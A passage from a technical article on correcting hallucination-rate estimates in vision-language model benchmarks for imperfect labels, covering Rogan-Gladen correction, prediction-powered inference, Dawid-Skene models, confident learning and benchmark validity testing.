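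The object detector marks 23 percent of mentions as hallucinated. The corrected rate is (0.23 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.08/0.80, or 10 percent, which matches the true rate.

The correction applies only to the rate. It implies that about 100 of the 1,000 mentions are hallucinated but doesn't identify them, so the labels still contain 135 false alarms and 5 misses.

A single agreement figure, such as the 97 percent that Kogilathota and colleagues report, isn't enough to correct a measured hallucination rate. Their judge marked about a tenth of all responses as hallucinated, so if 3 percent of its labels are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 13 percent.

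The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the audit adds its own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for model judges and give its approximate variance. For hallucination labels it is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n automatically labelled items, π is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The audit contains m₁ hallucinated and m₀ supported items. With 1,000 automatic labels and a separate random audit of 200 mentions, the object detector's corrected rate is 10 percent, plus or minus 6.8 points. The uncorrected rate of 23 percent is wrong, although its margin is smaller, at 2.6 points.

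The third term is the largest here because most mentions are supported and specificity is the lower of the two rates. An audit of 100 hallucinated and 100 supported mentions would therefore have a margin of error of 8.5 points, which is wider than a random audit's. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, with about ten items of each kind, and using its error rates to decide how to divide the rest of the audit between the two kinds. For this object detector, their rule gives about six supported mentions for every hallucinated one.

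The correction fails when an audit has too few items of one kind. The recommender study's MovieLens audit contained only three titles outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the automatic labels. In the example, the 200 human labels alone would estimate the hallucination rate to within 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited automatic labels. If a source is equally accurate on hallucinated and non-hallucinated items, it must be at least 85 percent accurate when half the items are hallucinated, and 93 percent when a tenth are. They tested seven judges on which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

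### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the audit only to learn error rates and ignores how many hallucinations it contains. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels directly and adjusts them with the automatic ones:

estimate = source's rate on all items + (human rate on the audit − source's rate on the audit)

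Suppose people mark 10.5 percent of the audited mentions as hallucinated, while the object detector marks 25 percent of the audited mentions and 23 percent of the full set. The corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 23 + (10.5 − 25) = 8.5 percent. The detector marked a larger share of the audited mentions than of the full set, which suggests that the audit contained slightly too many hallucinations.

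This adjustment is too strong if the automatic labels are poor. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on the audit + λ × (source's rate on all items − source's rate on the audit)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight in this example is about 0.34, which gives 9.8 percent. The table compares the margins when the true rate is 10 percent and people label 200 mentions.

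| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.5 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.34 | ±3.5 points |
| Weighted audit of 100 marks and 100 passes | ±2.7 points |

The weighted audit performs best because it uses half its human labels on marked mentions, where the correct label is least certain. For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

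Prediction-powered inference assumes that the audit represents the responses under study, including their share of hallucinations. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows that share to differ but assumes that the label source has the same error rates in both sets. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the Rogan-Gladen correction was the only one of five estimators that remained unbiased when the audit and the test set had different shares of correct answers. However, the simulations kept the judge's error rates constant, which is the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

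Both methods also need a suitable unit for calculating uncertainty, because mentions in one caption share an image and their errors may be related. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 when judging whether two items from different peer reviews were similar. It based these estimates on 164 pairs. Because pairs from the same paper may also have related errors, it calculated intervals by resampling whole papers instead of pairs. A captioning benchmark could similarly resample whole images instead of mentions.

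### When error rates differ between models

Benchmarks usually compare several models, and correcting all their hallucination rates with an audit of one model takes less work but can bias the comparison. Suppose two captioning models both hallucinate 10 percent of the objects they mention, but the second describes larger objects, which the object detector finds more easily. The detector's specificity is 0.85 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, and it marks 23 percent of the first model's mentions and 18.5 percent of the second's as hallucinated. If a team corrects both rates with the first model's audit, it will estimate the second model's hallucination rate at 4.4 percent instead of 10 percent.

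*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail on real, text-only data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
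| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much larger. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. A J of zero would mean that the judge was equally likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models' answers. The PPI++ estimate put the correct model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excludes the true value.

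In mathematics the two models were almost tied, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind, by 8.9 points. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

Similar differences are likely for hallucination labels, since Llama-3-8B's miss rate in Valjakka and colleagues' tests depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. Each evaluated model therefore needs its own audit, at least until several audits show that the error rates are stable.

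### Combining several imperfect labellers

The methods so far treat the audit labels as correct. Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 that needs no correct labels, only several labellers for the same items. It estimates every labeller's sensitivity and specificity together with the share of hallucinated items:

1. Start with a guess at each item's label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and calculate each labeller's error rates and the prevalence.
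3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is hallucinated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose two object detectors, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, mark a mention that a careful person passes. The person's rates are 0.90 and 0.98, and 10 percent of mentions are hallucinated. The two possibilities have these weights:

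- hallucinated: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0090
- supported: 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.98 = 0.0198

The probability of a hallucination is 0.0090/0.0288, or 31 percent, so the person's judgment outweighs the other two. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito and colleagues similarly gave trusted annotators' votes more weight by hand.

The model assumes that labellers err independently once the true label is fixed, and that each labeller's error rates are the same for every item. Neither assumption is safe for hallucination labels. If two object detectors both overlook small toasters, their agreement counts as strong evidence in the model, which may then underestimate the reliability of the person who saw the toaster. With three labellers, this problem can't be detected from the votes alone. The eight possible combinations of votes provide seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven unknowns (three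 sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence), so no degrees of freedom remain to test the fit.

The model also assumes that every item has one true label. For the man at the whiteboard, it would turn a real disagreement about the word "teacher" into a probability that one side is mistaken. SHEEP's individual marks would suit the method, but the analysis should include a small audit so that the estimates don't rest on agreement alone.

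### Finding suspect labels

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, identifies individual labels that are probably wrong. It uses the probabilities a classifier predicts for items it was not trained on. The threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier assigns to that class across items with that label. The method flags an item's label if the item's predicted probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold.

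For example, suppose the classifier's average probability of "supported" is 0.9 for items labelled "supported", and its average probability of "hallucinated" is 0.7 for items labelled "hallucinated". With these averages as thresholds, a mention labelled "hallucinated" is suspect if its probability of being supported is 0.95, because that exceeds 0.9, while a mention labelled "supported" is not suspect if its probability of being hallucinated is 0.6, because that falls below 0.7. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is less confident about one class than the other.

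Northcutt and colleagues later used the method on ImageNet and other well-known test sets. People confirmed that about half of the suspect labels were wrong, so the labels it flags need to be checked by a person before they are changed.

The method's main assumption is that the chance of a label error depends only on the item's true class. On POPE, it would probably find a person whom COCO's annotators happened to overlook, because they labelled most visible people correctly. But if they often labelled scooters as motorcycles, a classifier trained on their labels would learn to do the same, and the method wouldn't flag the errors. Like a recheck of disagreements, the method leaves shared errors in place, so the number of confirmed errors isn't an estimate of the total.

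### Labels fixed by construction

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating the hallucinations themselves. In FOIL, Shekhar and colleagues (2017) replaced a single word in correct captions, so they knew where the error was. In BEAF, Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024) edited the image instead. If a model says there is a kettle both before and after the kettle is removed, it hasn't responded to the change.

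These labels can still be wrong. If "dog" is changed to "cat" in a caption and the background contains a cat that the annotations missed, the altered caption is true. An edited photograph may keep the removed object's shadow or reflection, and a model might react to traces of the editing. The inserted errors also differ from the ones models make, since a single swapped word can be easier to spot than a plausible detail in a long description.

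For SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues had people write 100 wrong answers from scratch in each of four languages, without help from a language model. Each answer had to imitate a model's style and be coherent apart from its planted mistake. The guidelines encouraged mistakes about background objects or details that the question hadn't asked about.

The team then machine-translated every answer into the other three languages, which gave 1,600 in total, and corrected the translations by hand. The corrections protected the labels as well as the style, because the system used for French and Italian tended to drop everything after the first sentence, which could have deleted the planted mistake. The 1,600 answers are versions of only 400 originals, so similar results across the four languages are not independent confirmations.

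Annotators sometimes left the planted mistakes unmarked or gave them a different type, which Mickus and colleagues see as a limit on how subtle annotators' judgments can be. The writer's label is better evidence of whether an answer contains a mistake, but the annotators' marks better indicate whether readers would notice it. Because every answer contains a mistake, the set can be used to measure how often a label source misses mistakes, but it is of little use for measuring false alarms.

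A hallucination detector could also exploit writing style, because the human-written answers are the only ones that always contain a mistake. A simple classifier using only word and character patterns could usually distinguish them from model output, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.87. It identified Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL about as well, so the human style isn't unusually distinctive.

### Do constructed items rank systems the same way?

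Mickus and colleagues compared ten vision-language models as judges on human-written answers and on answers from each of five models. The judges' F1 scores on the human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers at 0.71 to 0.92. The paper reports that human-written answers gave the highest correlations. This is true on average, but Gemma 3's answers predicted the judges' results on Qwen3-VL's answers better than the human-written answers did.

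The SHROOM-Visions competition provides a larger test. Vázquez and colleagues ranked its teams separately on randomly sampled model answers and on human-written ones. The table shows the rank correlations between the two.

| Language | Correlation metric | Label-sensitive correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.802 | 0.684 | 0.828 |
| Chinese | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.734 |
| Italian | 0.869 | 0.847 | 0.910 |
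| French | 0.840 | 0.801 | 0.840 |

The broad order is similar, but a correlation of 0.575 allows large changes. Human-written answers agreed more closely with answers selected by a model judge, at 0.861 to 0.973.

The rankings probably differ partly because human-written and judge-selected answers contain more hallucinations than random ones. Many random answers have no marks, and the metrics reward a system for marking nothing on those, so cautious systems benefit more on random answers. Chance also plays a part, because each random set has fewer than 400 answers. Comparing rankings on two halves of a random set would show how much they change by chance alone. Without that comparison, human-written answers seem suitable for separating strong systems from weak ones, but not for choosing between systems of similar strength.

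### Testing the benchmark as a whole

In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) evaluated hallucination benchmarks using four tests from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. The revised paper covers six existing benchmarks and 20 versions of open-weight models, all from model families released in 2023.

- *Repeat test*: run the benchmark again with a different random seed and correlate the models' scores.
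- *Parallel forms*: do the same with reworded prompts. For yes-or-no questions, the new version is negated, so the right answer is reversed.
- *Content validity*: have people check what share of a sample of items is correct and clear.
- *Criterion validity*: correlate the benchmark's scores with people's judgments of the models' responses.

| Benchmark | Repeat test | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
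|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER, captions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.7938 |

POPE's content validity was 0.84, meaning that people rejected 16 percent of the sampled items. This agrees well with *RePOPE*, which found 14.6 percent of POPE's labels wrong or ambiguous when averaged over "yes" and "no" questions. POPE's near-perfect repeat test is not evidence that the labels are correct, because the second run uses the same wrong labels. Its high criterion validity is not evidence either, because the tested models ranged from near chance to fairly accurate, and noisy labels can still put such different models in roughly the right order.

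The low parallel-forms results mostly reflect how models respond to wording. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79 to 50 percent when the questions were negated, because it answered "no" to 98 percent of them. Newer models may handle negation better. For captions, the results were low because rewording the prompt changed the length. When "Describe the image" became "Provide a description of the image", the average caption from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and the model's CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 15.1 to 3.7 percent.

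Yan and colleagues also built a benchmark, HQH, with 4,000 manually reviewed questions. Its judge decides whether the main answer matches a reference and counts any extra hallucinated claims, instead of giving an overall score. HQH scored 0.9977 on the repeat test, 0.9856 on parallel forms and 0.9556 on criterion validity. Asking for narrower decisions probably helped, but the judge doesn't see the image, so its counts of extra claims should be audited separately.

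### What a benchmark should report about its labels

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results from model judges. Together with the errors measured in other label sources, it suggests that a benchmark should report the following:

- **The unit, the criterion and the full instructions.** With an unsuitable criterion in its prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged two-thirds of one model's sound answers.
- **The evidence available to the label source.** A judge without the image can't check a bread bin that the reference answer leaves out.
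- **The audit's design and all four counts**, meaning hallucinated and supported items that the source marked and passed. In the recommender study, the judge made 24 errors, but 8 went one way and 16 the other, so the measured rate moved by only 4 points.
- **Sensitivity and specificity for each evaluated model**, with intervals, and separately for short and long responses. Fiedler's biology example shows what can happen when two models share one correction.
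- **The number of ambiguous items, the rule for handling them and the individual votes.** The voting rule alone can change a hallucination rate by tens of percentage points.
- **The version of the labels.** InternVL2.5-26B ranks first on POPE's original labels and tenth on the corrected ones.
- **The source of a hallucination detector's training labels.** If the same source also labelled the test set, the detector can gain points by repeating its mistakes.
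- **The raw and corrected rates, with an interval that includes the audit's uncertainty.** If the source's J is low or differs between models, the benchmark should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.
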